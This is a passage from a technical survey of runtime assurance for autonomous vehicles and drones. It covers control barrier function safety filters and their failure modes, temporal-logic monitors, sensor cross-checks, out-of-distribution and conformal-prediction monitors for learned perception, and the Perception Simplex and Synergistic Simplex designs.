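Designers who don't know the recoverable set might try using the distance itself, h = d. But then ḣ = −v, which does not contain u, so the barrier condition puts no limit on the command. This h has *relative degree* two, meaning that u first appears in its second derivative. An *exponential CBF* solves this by applying the barrier idea once for each derivative. In the form that Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, use, the limit for the car is

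u ≤ γ₁γ₂d − (γ₁ + γ₂)v,

where γ₁ and γ₂ play the role of α.

If both are 1 per second, the filter leaves the request for +2 unchanged until the car is 42 m from the barrier. It then commands braking that rises to about 13 m/s², but the brakes can supply only 5, so the car hits the barrier at 5.7 m/s (about 20 km/h). The safety theorem for exponential CBFs does not cover this case, because it assumes that the plant can carry out whatever command the condition requires. Smaller values of γ would make the car brake earlier, but the method does not specify how small they have to be.

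Some systems don't have a fixed relative degree. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan give the example of a drone hovering beside a wall. While the drone is level, neither its thrust nor its roll rate immediately affects its sideways acceleration, but once it tilts, its thrust does. Standard CBFs generally can't handle this change in relative degree.

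### Backup CBFs

A *backup CBF* keeps the system in the implicit safe set described earlier, which the computer tests by simulating the backup for T seconds, so engineers don't need a formula for the set. Let ϕ be a safety margin, such as d for the car, and let φ(τ; x) again be the simulated state after τ seconds. The filter requires

∇ϕ(φ(τ; x))·Q(τ)[f(x) + g(x)u] + α(ϕ(φ(τ; x))) ≥ 0 for all τ from 0 to T,

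along with a similar condition that keeps the end of the maneuver in the terminal set. The matrix Q(τ) describes how much a small change in the present state would move the simulated state at time τ. It starts as the identity matrix and follows dQ/dτ = JQ, where J contains the partial derivatives of the dynamics under the backup. The computer can therefore calculate Q along with the trajectory. In practice, it applies the condition at a finite number of times.

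For the car, the simulated distance after τ seconds of braking is d − vτ + bτ²/2. When the car stops, at τ = v/b, this distance equals the leftover gap h, and the condition becomes u ≤ b(αh/v − 1). The simulation gives the same limit as before without using the formula for the recoverable set.

There may still be no command that satisfies all the conditions. At τ = 0, the car's condition is −v + αd ≥ 0, which does not depend on the command. With α = 1, a car travelling at 5 m/s and 4 m from the barrier fails this condition, even though it needs only 2.5 m to stop.

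Alan and De Schutter (2025), in *Uniform Feasibility For Smoothed Backup Control Barrier Functions*, show how engineers can rule out this problem in advance. They combine the margins hᵢ into a single smooth function, the *soft minimum*

−(1/p) log Σ exp(−p hᵢ).

It never exceeds the smallest margin and approaches that margin as p grows. For a bounded safe set, they derive a value of p above which the filter always has a permitted command, provided that the backup keeps the terminal set safe and its trajectories meet a safety condition at the boundary.

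*Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) extends the method to disturbances by adding a margin for how far the real trajectory could drift from the simulated one. This margin need not keep growing as the simulation gets longer if the backup controller pulls nearby trajectories together.

### Predictive safety filters

A backup CBF relies on one fixed escape maneuver, whereas a *predictive safety filter* searches for one. It is based on model predictive control, which plans a sequence of commands, carries out the first and then plans again. In each cycle, the filter chooses commands u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) to

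minimize ‖u₀ − u_untrusted‖²,

subject to three requirements: the predicted states must be safe, the commands must respect the actuator limits, and the last state must be in the terminal set. Only u₀ has to be close to the untrusted command. The others form an escape plan. As in black-box Simplex, what remains of a valid plan stays valid, so if the model is exact, a filter that starts with a valid plan will always have one.

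With a cycle of 0.1 s, this filter would pass the car's request for +2 m/s² unchanged until 42.8 m. At 41.5 m, it would reduce the command to −1.2 m/s², the highest acceleration after which full braking can still stop the car in time. In the next cycle, it would have to brake fully. The filter is almost as abrupt as a switch because its cost function doesn't penalize harsh braking later in the plan. Designers can add such a penalty, but the filter will then intervene earlier.

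For nonlinear dynamics or a region with obstacles, the search for a plan is generally no longer a quadratic program. The solver may then be slow, as in the earlier comparison with gatekeeper, or fail to find a valid plan.

### Filters that use reachable sets

Simulating a single trajectory ignores uncertainty, but computing reachable sets is usually too slow for a control loop. Llanes and colleagues avoid both problems by bounding the reachable set using *mixed monotonicity*, which separates the effects that increase each variable from those that decrease it. If the strength of the car's brakes is uncertain, the weakest brakes always give the highest speed and the shortest remaining distance, so simulating the weakest and strongest brakes bounds everything in between. In general, one simulation of a system with twice as many variables produces a box that is guaranteed to contain the reachable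 set.

The filter simulates the backup for up to a second and looks for the time when the box is most safely inside a known invariant set. It then applies a barrier condition to the box's corners, combined with a soft minimum. If the quadratic program has no solution, the backup takes over.

Llanes and colleagues tested this on two 700 g quadrotors flying in the same vertical plane, which they described with eight variables. An unsafe controller directed both to the same point, but the filter kept them apart. Computing the reachable set took less than 5 ms, and the optimization less than 1 ms. The whole calculation most often took between 2.5 and 3 ms on a small onboard computer, well within the 10 ms available at 100 Hz.

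The number of corners doubles with each added variable, from 256 for eight variables to 65,536 for sixteen. Llanes and colleagues also assumed extremely small disturbances, limiting unexplained sideways acceleration to 5 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², which even a slight draft would exceed. The flight is good evidence that the calculation is fast enough for a small drone, but it gives little indication of how much wind the guarantee could cover.

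### Blending two commands

*Blending* doesn't need derivatives of h or an optimization. The plant receives a weighted average of the two commands,

u = (1 − λ)u_untrusted + λu_backup,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and rises as the system gets closer to the edge of the safe set. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use λ = e^(−β max(0, h)), where h is the margin found by simulating the backup and β is a tuning constant. If we use the car's leftover gap for h and set β to 0.1 per meter, a request for +2 becomes +1.6 at 68 m, −2 at 45.6 m and −5 at 40 m.

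Blending is safe if λ = 1 on the boundary. The state changes continuously, so it can leave the set only through the boundary, where the plant receives only the backup's command, which keeps it in the set. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) gives a short proof of this kind, and Singletary and colleagues state the result as a theorem. They require the backup to keep the terminal set invariant, and both controllers' commands and λ to vary continuously with the state, although the untrusted command may jump over time. If each actuator can produce any value between its limits, any blend of two commands within those limits is also feasible.

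Jäger and colleagues, however, argue that it is hard to prove a blended system both safe and stable, because the two commands can cancel each other out or create unintended equilibria.

For example, suppose a robot's untrusted controller drives toward a wall at 1 m/s and its backup reverses at 1 m/s. With β = 0.1 per meter, the commands cancel 6.9 m from the wall, and the robot stops there. It will never reach a goal 3 m from the wall, although it could do so safely. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only whether the robot stays in the safe set. To show that the robot will also finish its task, engineers have to analyze the blend with each untrusted controller, and so lose much of the benefit of runtime assurance.

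Blending also changes commands that are already safe. At 45.6 m, it would change a requested −3 m/s² to −4.1 m/s², while the CBF filter with α = 5 would leave the request unchanged.

### How correcting filters can go wrong

#### Conflicting constraints

Suppose the car is 44 m from the barrier and traveling at 20 m/s, so a filter with α = 1 requires it to brake at 4 m/s² or more. A truck is following closely, and a second constraint limits braking to 3 m/s² to avoid a rear-end collision. The car can satisfy either constraint alone, but no command satisfies both.

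A similar conflict can arise when engineers add a constraint that drives the system toward a target state. Choi and colleagues note that designers often relax this constraint to give safety priority, but then they may lose the guarantee that the state stays bounded.

One solution is to use a single backup for all the safety constraints. Singletary and colleagues do this by defining the overall margin as the smallest of the individual margins, so a state is in the safe set only if the backup can satisfy every constraint from there. For the car, this would mean staying far enough from the barrier that gentle braking is always sufficient.

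#### Unwanted equilibria

A filter can also stop a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is behind a long wall and the untrusted controller always steers straight toward the goal. The filter removes the part of each command that points into the wall, so the robot slides along the wall to the point nearest the goal. There, the whole command points into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. Changing α affects how quickly the robot approaches the wall but not where it gets stuck.

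*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these equilibria, along with trajectories that cycle or grow without limit. It cites Chen, Mestres and colleagues, who found that the equilibria and their stability do not depend on the choice of CBF. The robot needs a planner to propose a detour around the wall.

#### Chattering

According to Jäger and colleagues, small fluctuations in the state near the boundary can turn the safety constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands jump and wears out actuators. In the car, the severity depends on α. At 20 m/s, an error of 1 m in the measured distance shifts the limit on u by 0.25 m/s² if α is 1, by 1.25 m/s² if α is 5, and by 12.5 m/s² if α is 50, which is more than the whole range from full braking to full acceleration. A filter with a small α therefore produces fairly smooth commands even with noisy sensors, but one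 with a large α can chatter as badly as a switch.

#### Unstable hidden dynamics

Choi and colleagues found that a filter can satisfy its safety constraint while another part of the state grows without limit. Their simplest example is

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃,

where the filter has to keep x₁ ≥ 0. Without a filter, the controller brings all three variables to a steady state, whether a is −1 or 1. With the filter, it still does so for a = −1. For a = 1, the filter keeps x₁ from becoming negative, but x₃ grows without limit.

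The filter is an exponential CBF with rates of 2 and 3, which keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ from becoming negative. Their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is part of ẋ₃ and so can't be negative either. If a = 1 and x₃ is positive, x₃ can therefore only increase. The unfiltered controller can reduce x₃ by making 3x₁ + x₂ negative for a while, but the filter prevents this. The filter intervened even though the unfiltered controller kept x₁ nonnegative, because x₁ was falling faster than the filter allowed.

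Engineers call a system *minimum phase* if its remaining variables are stable while a controller holds the regulated one at its target. Choi and colleagues adapt this idea to control barrier functions (CBFs) and prove conditions under which the whole state can stay bounded. For a linear system with one input, the remaining variables must be stable on their own.

Nonlinear systems can be less restrictive. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, a simple filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright but let the cart drift away. Choi and colleagues then designed a controller that stabilized the cart as well. This controller stopped the drift when the filter's rate γ was 10 per second, but not when it was 2. They also show that a second input can help because the filter can use it to stabilize the hidden variables. These results assume unlimited inputs, so actuator limits could make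 the problem worse.

A backup-based filter can avoid this failure if its terminal set limits every variable. If the backup must always be able to reach that set within T seconds, no variable can drift indefinitely. For the cart, the terminal set would have to limit the cart's position as well as the pole's angle.

### The case for switching and the case for correcting

Supporters of correcting filters emphasize smoothness. Hobbs and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated vehicle heading toward an obstacle, with ten decisions per second. The switching designs jumped between full acceleration and full deceleration. The correcting filters intervened more gradually but were slightly more conservative because of α.

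Smoothness matters most when a person shares control. Singletary and colleagues regard switching as disruptive because it takes all control from the pilot. Their F-16 flight tests used blending so that pilots would keep some authority even during sustained flight along a limit. A switching design would either keep alternating between pilot and backup or hold the aircraft away from the limit. With blending, changes in λ still caused mild oscillations near the altitude limits.

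Jäger and colleagues prefer switching, partly because its computing time is easier to bound. If the command does not enter the system's equations linearly, finding the nearest safe command can become a nonconvex problem, which may take an unpredictable time to solve. Their decision logic took, on average, about a hundredth of the time that Llanes and colleagues' filter usually took.

Most of this difference, however, seems to come from how the two systems predict future states. Jäger and colleagues computed their recoverable sets in advance, while Llanes and colleagues computed reachable sets during flight and spent only about 0.5 ms on the optimization. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of reachable sets in a switching design. Each decision took about 1 ms for a system with five variables,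 on different hardware.

A filter with few constraints may not need an iterative solver. The car's limit is a single formula, and *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* presents a closed-form solution for backup CBFs. Computing time is therefore mainly a concern for filters that must solve nonconvex problems.

A stronger argument for switching is that it is easier to prove safe. A switching proof needs a backup that keeps the recoverable set invariant and a reliable test of whether the next state is in that set. A proof for a CBF filter also has to show that a permitted command always exists and that the solver finds it. The barrier condition assumes continuous correction, but a computer holds each command until its next cycle. Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller in case the quadratic program has no solution, as Llanes and colleagues do. Engineers then have to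 verify a switch as well as the filter.

Correction works well for limits that a vehicle can approach gradually, such as a maximum altitude or the distance to a barrier. It is less suitable when the safe options are far apart. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a command halfway between the two would steer into it. A switching design can send the car to one side and keep the other as a backup while both are possible.

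## Building monitors for requirements, sensors and learned perception

The designs described so far assume that the monitor has the correct state and only needs to test whether that state is recoverable. Real vehicles also need monitors for timing and equipment requirements, for sensor errors, and often for a neural network that turns camera images into positions.

### From a written requirement to a formula

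In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu (2022) describe an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading error, the angle between its direction and the runway's. A simple controller steers by these two estimates. They want an alarm if a large heading error lasts for about ten seconds, because the aircraft may then be heading off the runway.

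To make this exact, engineers must decide when an error becomes large and when it has ended. He and colleagues use 10° and 8°. With one reading per second, the requirement can be written as

□(|e| > 10° → ◇[0,9] |e| ≤ 8°),

where e is the heading error, □ means "at every reading", → means "implies", and ◇[0,9] means "at some reading between 0 and 9 seconds later". In other words, a reading of 8° or less must follow every reading above 10° within nine seconds. The notation is *metric temporal logic*, which adds time limits to a logic of "always" and "eventually".

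| Time | Heading error | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4° | Requirement met for this reading |
| 1 s | 12° | Undecided until 10 s at the latest |
| 2 s | 13° | Undecided until 11 s at the latest |
| 3 s | 9° | Met for this reading; the previous two remain undecided |
| 4 s | 7° | Met for this reading and for the two undecided ones |

Now suppose the error rises to 11° at 20 s and is still above 8° at 29 s. The deadline for the reading at 20 s has passed, so the monitor raises the alarm. At the system's speed limit of 5 m/s, an aircraft 11° off course moves 8.6 m sideways in those nine seconds, and the designer has to check that the runway is wide enough for that drift.

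The slightly different formula that He and colleagues printed requires the error to stay above 10° *until* it is 8° or less. A reading of 9° satisfies neither part, so the formula, taken literally, would raise an alarm immediately, even during the harmless recovery in the table. Tracing a few readings by hand is an easy way to find such mistakes.

### Which requirements a monitor can decide

While the aircraft is moving, the monitor has only the readings so far, so *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* uses three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation would satisfy the requirement, "false" if none would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. A *bad prefix* is a sequence of events for which the verdict is "false".

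The possible verdicts depend on the requirement:

- "The speed never exceeds 5 m/s" can turn out false during a run, but not true, because the aircraft might still speed up.
- "The aircraft eventually reaches the end of the runway" can turn out true, but not false, because it might still get there.
- "The aircraft reaches the end within five minutes" can turn out either way.
- "The aircraft keeps returning to its base forever" can never be decided, because any number of visits might be followed by none.

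Every violation of a *safety property* has a bad prefix, so a monitor can detect it at some point. The speed limit and the five-minute deadline are both safety properties. Adding a deadline is often the easiest way to make a vague goal checkable.

Detecting a violation is too late for runtime assurance, since no controller can undo it. The 2019 design therefore runs the monitor on simulated future states. It also treats the monitor's memory as part of the system's state. Suppose two aircraft are in the same position with a heading error of 12°, but one has had this error for one second and the other for eight. A backup that needs three seconds to straighten the aircraft can correct the first in time but not the second. The recoverable set must therefore be defined over how long the error has lasted, as well as position and heading.

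### Generating the monitor's code

Several tools generate the code for such checks from the requirement, so engineers don't have to write it by hand. The tools also help show that the monitor won't run out of memory or take too long.

*R2U2* (Rozier and Schumann, 2017) describes a tool that turns each formula about the future into two small programs. One issues a verdict as soon as the data determine it, and can issue verdicts for several earlier readings at once, as it did at 4 s in the table. The other outputs "true", "false" or "maybe" at every step, which also shows that the monitor is still running. Engineers can calculate the longest delay from the formula, and in this example it is nine seconds. To limit memory use, R2U2 merges consecutive identical verdicts.

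R2U2 runs as ordinary software or on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Engineers can load new formulas onto the chip, for example between takeoff and landing, without redesigning the circuits. R2U2 can also read data from the aircraft's communication bus without changing the flight software, so that software does not have to be recertified.

RTLola, the subject of *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), uses equations over streams of data instead of logical formulas. This suits requirements that involve counts, averages or geometry. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, apply it to ADS-B, the radio system through which aircraft broadcast their positions. One requirement is that a second sensor confirm the ADS-B data every ten seconds. Every ten seconds, their monitor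 counts the confirmations from the last ten seconds and raises an alarm if there were none.

This translation is looser than the requirement. If confirmations arrive at 1 s and 19 s, the counts at 10 s and 20 s are both one, so the monitor misses a gap of 18 seconds. The requirement is based on a possible closing speed of 600 knots, at which two aircraft would get about 2.5 km closer in the eight extra seconds. Counting every second instead would reveal any gap within 11 seconds.

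Before an RTLola monitor runs, the compiler checks that the equations have a unique result, puts them in order, and calculates how many past values each stream must store. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (2020) describes this advance memory bound as a feature of Lola, the language family that includes RTLola. The framework can then produce Rust code, C code or an FPGA design. *An Intermediate Program Representation for Optimizing Stream-Based Languages* (2025) describes a newer compiler whose Rust code can run on microcontrollers. In its drone example, each nearby aircraft adds a stream instance, so designers must also limit the number of aircraft to limit total memory.

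Generated code can still implement the wrong requirement. In another example from Torens and colleagues, the error in the bearing to a distant aircraft must not exceed 0.8°. The printed specification reverses the comparison, so the alarm would sound when the error is acceptable. The printed Rust excerpt also applies the arctangent to a different expression than the specification does. These may only be typing errors in the paper, but they show why reviewers still need to compare the requirement, specification and code. The compiler helps by labeling each piece of code with the part of the specification it implements.

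Copilot, a third tool, generates C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, which proves that the generated code is correct. The description in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) of Copilot's verification as limited to ruling out arithmetic errors is therefore out of date. NASA's Langley Research Center flew monitors verified with CopilotVerifier on drones, where they warned of impending dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The evidence that the monitors would not crash or exceed their time and memory limits is weaker than a proof, because it came from randomized tests and memory measurements.

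### How long to wait before believing an alarm

Suppose the monitor in the braking example checks the car's sensors ten times a second and wrongly detects danger in 1% of the checks. It would raise 360 false alarms in the 36,000 checks it makes each hour, far too many for a system that slams on the brakes.

The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If errors are independent, three consecutive false detections have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. The car would then have about one false alarm every 28 hours. The two extra checks take 0.2 s, which raises the switching limit at 20 m/s from 51.4 m to 57.3 m.

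The wait can also be longer than 0.2 s, because a missed detection restarts the count. If each check detects a real danger 95% of the time, three checks in a row all detect it only 86% of the time.

Sensor errors are also rarely independent, which is a more serious problem. Low sun that blinds a camera in one image will probably blind it in the next. Suppose 1% of readings are still false, but each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The errors then come in 36 bursts an hour, averaging ten readings each. Since 81% of the bursts last for at least three readings, the three-in-a-row rule gives about 29 false alarms an hour, roughly 800 times the estimate for independent errors. Dirt on the lens can last all day, so no reasonable wait would filter it out. Engineers therefore need to measure how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

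He and colleagues use two kinds of filter for the taxiing aircraft. One ignores heading outputs outside the normal range if they last less than two seconds. The other allows at most three such episodes in 20 seconds, so it can catch a network that keeps producing errors too short for the first filter to flag.

### Checking one sensor against another

A second sensor can expose errors that repeated readings from the first would not, if the two fail for different reasons. ADS-B reports from other aircraft need such a check because they may be wrong or faked by an attacker. The rules that Torens and colleagues implement allow automatic avoidance maneuvers only if a second sensor has confirmed the other aircraft's position. The two measurements must agree to within 0.25 nautical miles (463 m) in range and 200 feet in altitude, and be no more than a quarter of a second apart.

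If the check fails, the monitor restricts what the collision-avoidance function may do, for instance by blocking warnings or allowing only horizontal maneuvers. The system does not need a separate backup because the function assists a pilot who can also look out of the window. An aircraft without a pilot would need another way to avoid traffic.

The error limits for this check again assume that the errors are independent. The six sources of error have limits between 69 and 185 m, and taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined limit of 367 m. But if all six errors reached their limits in the same direction, they would total 846 m, and the monitor would reject a genuine aircraft.

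### Monitors for a learned taxiing system

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a design for runway taxiing that combines several cross-checks. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline without using the neural network:

- The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements and is the preferred source.
- The computer-vision monitor finds the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
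- The inertial monitor adds up acceleration measurements and is the last resort. A constant error of just 0.01 m/s² would put its estimate off by 18 m after a minute.

The decision logic uses the estimate with the highest confidence and predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it stopped. It then issues a normal, slow or halt command. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

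Cofer tested the design with networks that were deliberately trained poorly. One was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The presentation doesn't report failure rates or the number of unnecessary stops, so it shows that the design can work but not how well.

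The three monitors are also not fully independent, because the vision estimate resets the GPS position and the better of the two provides the inertial monitor's starting point. A mistake in the vision software could therefore spread to all three. Cofer also raises the broader concern that engineers may not always be able to build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they protect.

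Schumann and He studied a similar taxiing system in the X-Plane flight simulator to find out when a monitor should distrust the network. In the 2022 study with Yu, they varied the aircraft's starting position and heading. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centerline, and about half stayed within 40 feet. Results were better when the aircraft started to the left. Each run took about three minutes, so their software chose new test cases near the boundary between success and failure, where they would be most informative.

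The time of day also affected performance. The network's training images all came from 9 a.m. Early in the morning the runway was too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the picture. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) turns this finding into a rule that the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. That window looks too long, because the same paper reports that performance drops after 2 p.m., and the earlier study found it satisfactory only until about 1 p.m.

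The dirt monitor is more selective. A conventional program finds blocked parts of the image and compares them with a map of the areas where dirt affects the network most, which are near the horizon and close to the front wheel. Dirt elsewhere has little effect, so a monitor that reacted to every spot would cause many false alarms. He and Schumann also had a second network that performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. If dirt appears in an area critical for the first network, the decision logic switches to the second.

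Such a switch can keep the aircraft moving, but the second network is no more verified than the first. The evidence for trusting it in those conditions comes from statistical tests in one simulator. He and Schumann therefore keep a verified fallback in case neither network meets the requirements. Their results show where the networks fail, but not how many failures the complete monitor prevents.

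### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Rules about daylight and dirt cover only the problems that engineers have thought of. *Out-of-distribution detection* tries to recognize any input that differs from the training data. One common method takes the network's internal features z for an image and computes

√((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)),

where μ is the average of the features over the training images and Σ describes how they vary together. The result is roughly the number of standard deviations between the new image and a typical one. If it exceeds a threshold, the monitor treats the network's output as unreliable.

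The method measures only how familiar an image is, and the network may handle a strange image well or misread an ordinary one. Cofer uses a similar confidence monitor mainly to decide when the aircraft may resume normal taxiing after slowing down or stopping. The position monitors are still running then, so they may catch the error if the network wrongly regains control.

Whether a situation resembles the training data can also depend on more than the image. In the training data that He and Schumann examined, every run began at the start of the runway, so an aircraft joining halfway along would be outside the training conditions even in the same weather and light. Their monitor checks for this using the aircraft's position and speed when taxiing begins.

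### What conformal prediction promises

*Conformal prediction* adds an error margin to a network's output. Engineers collect n new examples with known answers, measure the network's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For coverage of 1 − α, they use the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the margin. With 999 examples and a target of 95%, this is the 950th error. If that error is 1.2 m, the monitor allows for every position within 1.2 m of the network's estimate, a range that has at least a 95% probability of containing the true position.

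The guarantee holds for any network because a worse network gets a wider margin. But it requires the new example to be *exchangeable* with the earlier ones, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely. Examples drawn at random from the same conditions meet this requirement. It fails if, for instance, all the calibration images are from the morning and the new image is from the afternoon.

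Coverage of 95% is also an average. Suppose 90% of images are clear and 10% are foggy, and the range misses the true position in 1% of the clear images and 41% of the foggy ones. The overall miss rate is exactly 5%, but the monitor is nearly useless in fog. The 95% figure also does not apply to a whole journey. At ten images a second, a 5% miss rate means 1,800 misses an hour, many of them probably in a row.

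*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, warns that separate 95% ranges for 13 quantities contain all 13 true values only 51% of the time if the errors are independent. It also warns that calibration on journeys made with one controller does not by itself hold for another, so after retraining the controller, engineers would have to recalibrate or find a guarantee that doesn't depend on it.

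### Acting safely when the state is uncertain

As with the sensor errors in the braking example, the monitor must check every state that the data allow. Let C be the set of those states, and let A(x) be the set of commands that are safe in state x. The monitor may then approve only commands in

⋂ A(x), taken over every x in C.

Suppose the car is 68 m from the barrier at 20 m/s, and its sensors cannot distinguish a dry road from a wet one. The car needs 40 m to stop if the road is dry and 66.7 m if it is wet, so braking now is safe either way. Keeping its speed for another half second would leave 58 m, which is enough only if the road is dry. The monitor must therefore reject the request to keep going, even if the road is probably dry. If no requested command is safe in every possible state, the backup takes over.

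The paper proves that cleverer decision logic cannot avoid this cost. Let α be the largest acceptable probability of approving the command on a wet road, β the probability of rejecting it on a dry road, and δ the *total variation distance* between the sensor data from the two roads. This distance is the most by which the probability of any event in the data can differ between them. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

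On a wet road, the monitor approves the command with a probability of at most α. On a dry road, this probability is 1 − β by definition, and it can be at most δ higher than on a wet road. Therefore 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which proves that α + β ≥ 1 − δ.

If δ is 0.1 and α is 0.001, the monitor must reject the command at least 89.9% of the time on a dry road. More data helps only if the sensor responds differently to wet and dry roads, so a thousand pictures will not improve a monitor whose camera cannot distinguish them. Designers can add a sensor that measures grip, allow the car to operate only in dry weather, or accept the earlier braking.

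### Controllers that keep trying

Many modern planners propose several actions or try again after a rejection, which can defeat a monitor that works well on single proposals, even if the planner wasn't designed to evade it. Suppose a statistical test wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals. If a planner submits ten unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 proposals, it is about 92%.

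Correlated errors can help here. If the test errs on all the proposals or on none, the risk remains 5%. But if it never errs on more than one at a time, the risk rises to 50% for ten proposals and 100% for twenty. Engineers who don't know how the errors are related must allow for this worst case.

According to the paper's main theorem, the monitor must instead produce a set of approved actions in each cycle, with only a small probability that the set contains any unsafe action. This condition is necessary and sufficient for limiting the risk of carrying out an unsafe proposal from an arbitrary controller. It is sufficient because the controller can only choose from the set, and necessary because the worst possible controller would pick an unsafe action whenever the set contained one.

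The risks add up over a journey. With ten decisions a second and a risk of one in a million for each, the bound on the total risk after an hour is 3.6%, plus any risk that the backup or its safety proof is flawed. It is better to calculate a range of states that contains the true state throughout the journey with high probability. If the monitor then checks every proposal against that range by a fixed calculation, further proposals add no risk, because all the statistical risk is in the state estimate.

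The guarantee also requires that the controller cannot bypass the monitor. A rule that skips the check when a planner reports high confidence would violate this requirement, since a faulty planner might always report high confidence. The paper contains no experiments and leaves open how to compute the safe actions. It supports the claim that an untrusted controller can change without a new safety argument, but only if the monitor meets these conditions.

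### Perception Simplex: a simple check for missed obstacles

A monitor for a self-driving car can be wrong in a more basic way if its list of obstacles comes from the same network as the car's plan. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined four fatal crashes involving automated driving. In three, the car had not detected a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

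Their solution is a second obstacle detector that is simple enough to analyze. It can leave out classification because avoiding a collision requires knowing which space is occupied, but not whether a truck or a pedestrian occupies it. The detector uses a geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering to group points measured by lidar, a laser distance sensor. The algorithm takes about 40 ms per scan on a single processor core.

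Under stated conditions, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. This gives the car a speed limit. Suppose k is 1 cm per meter and b is 10 cm. The detector will find an obstacle 60 cm high once it is within 50 m. With a 0.4 s delay at steady speed and braking at 5 m/s², the car can stop in that distance from 20.4 m/s (73 km/h). If it must also avoid objects 30 cm high, detection is certain only within 20 m and the limit falls to 12.2 m/s (44 km/h).

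If the simple detector finds a dangerous obstacle that the network has missed, the car brakes to a stop. The guarantee assumes working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover oncoming traffic or a pedestrian stepping into the road.

### Synergistic Simplex: letting the monitor use the network

Perception Simplex often brakes for harmless objects because its detector doesn't identify which lane they are in. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) proposes letting the safety software use the network's lane detection. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores those further away.

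Using unverified information in a safety monitor would normally invalidate the monitor's safety proof. One paper represents the driving software as a graph in which arrows show where faults can spread. It proves that if only the network's obstacle detector fails, the monitor can still protect the car while using a function that has no path to or from that detector. The monitor must not use a function that feeds the detector, because one fault could then disable both the network and the monitor.

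The result depends on lane detection being correct. If both lane and obstacle detection fail, the monitor may decide that an obstacle ahead is in another lane. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone causes a failure, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so without protection, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault spreads to the monitor. The overall failure probability is then

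- f₁ with Perception Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor.

The added risk is not always small, although the paper calls it "marginally higher". With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the three figures are 10%, 50.5% and 91%.

How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But lane and obstacle detection can count as independent in their graph even if both use the same camera and lidar data. Glare or an unfamiliar road could then make both fail. The proof does not cover such a joint failure, in which Perception Simplex would still brake for the obstacle.

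The researchers tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs per setting. They simulated a missed obstacle by replaying commands the network had issued on an empty road.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed | Mean time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
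| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

The lane information removed much of the unnecessary braking, and there were no collisions. But the tests had no other traffic and assumed correct lane detection, so they did not measure the risk the new design adds.

Synergistic Simplex can also send information the other way. If the monitor rejects a plan, it tells the planner where the obstacle is and asks for another plan before braking. Retrying adds no risk if the monitor never approves an unsafe plan, which the safety theorem assumes. The network used in CARLA could not accept information about obstacles from the monitor, so the researchers tested this feature in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, in some cases because the planner changed lanes before the car reached the braking zone. The researchers did not report how the same planner performed without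 the extra information, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

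## Proving the whole design and making the case for certification

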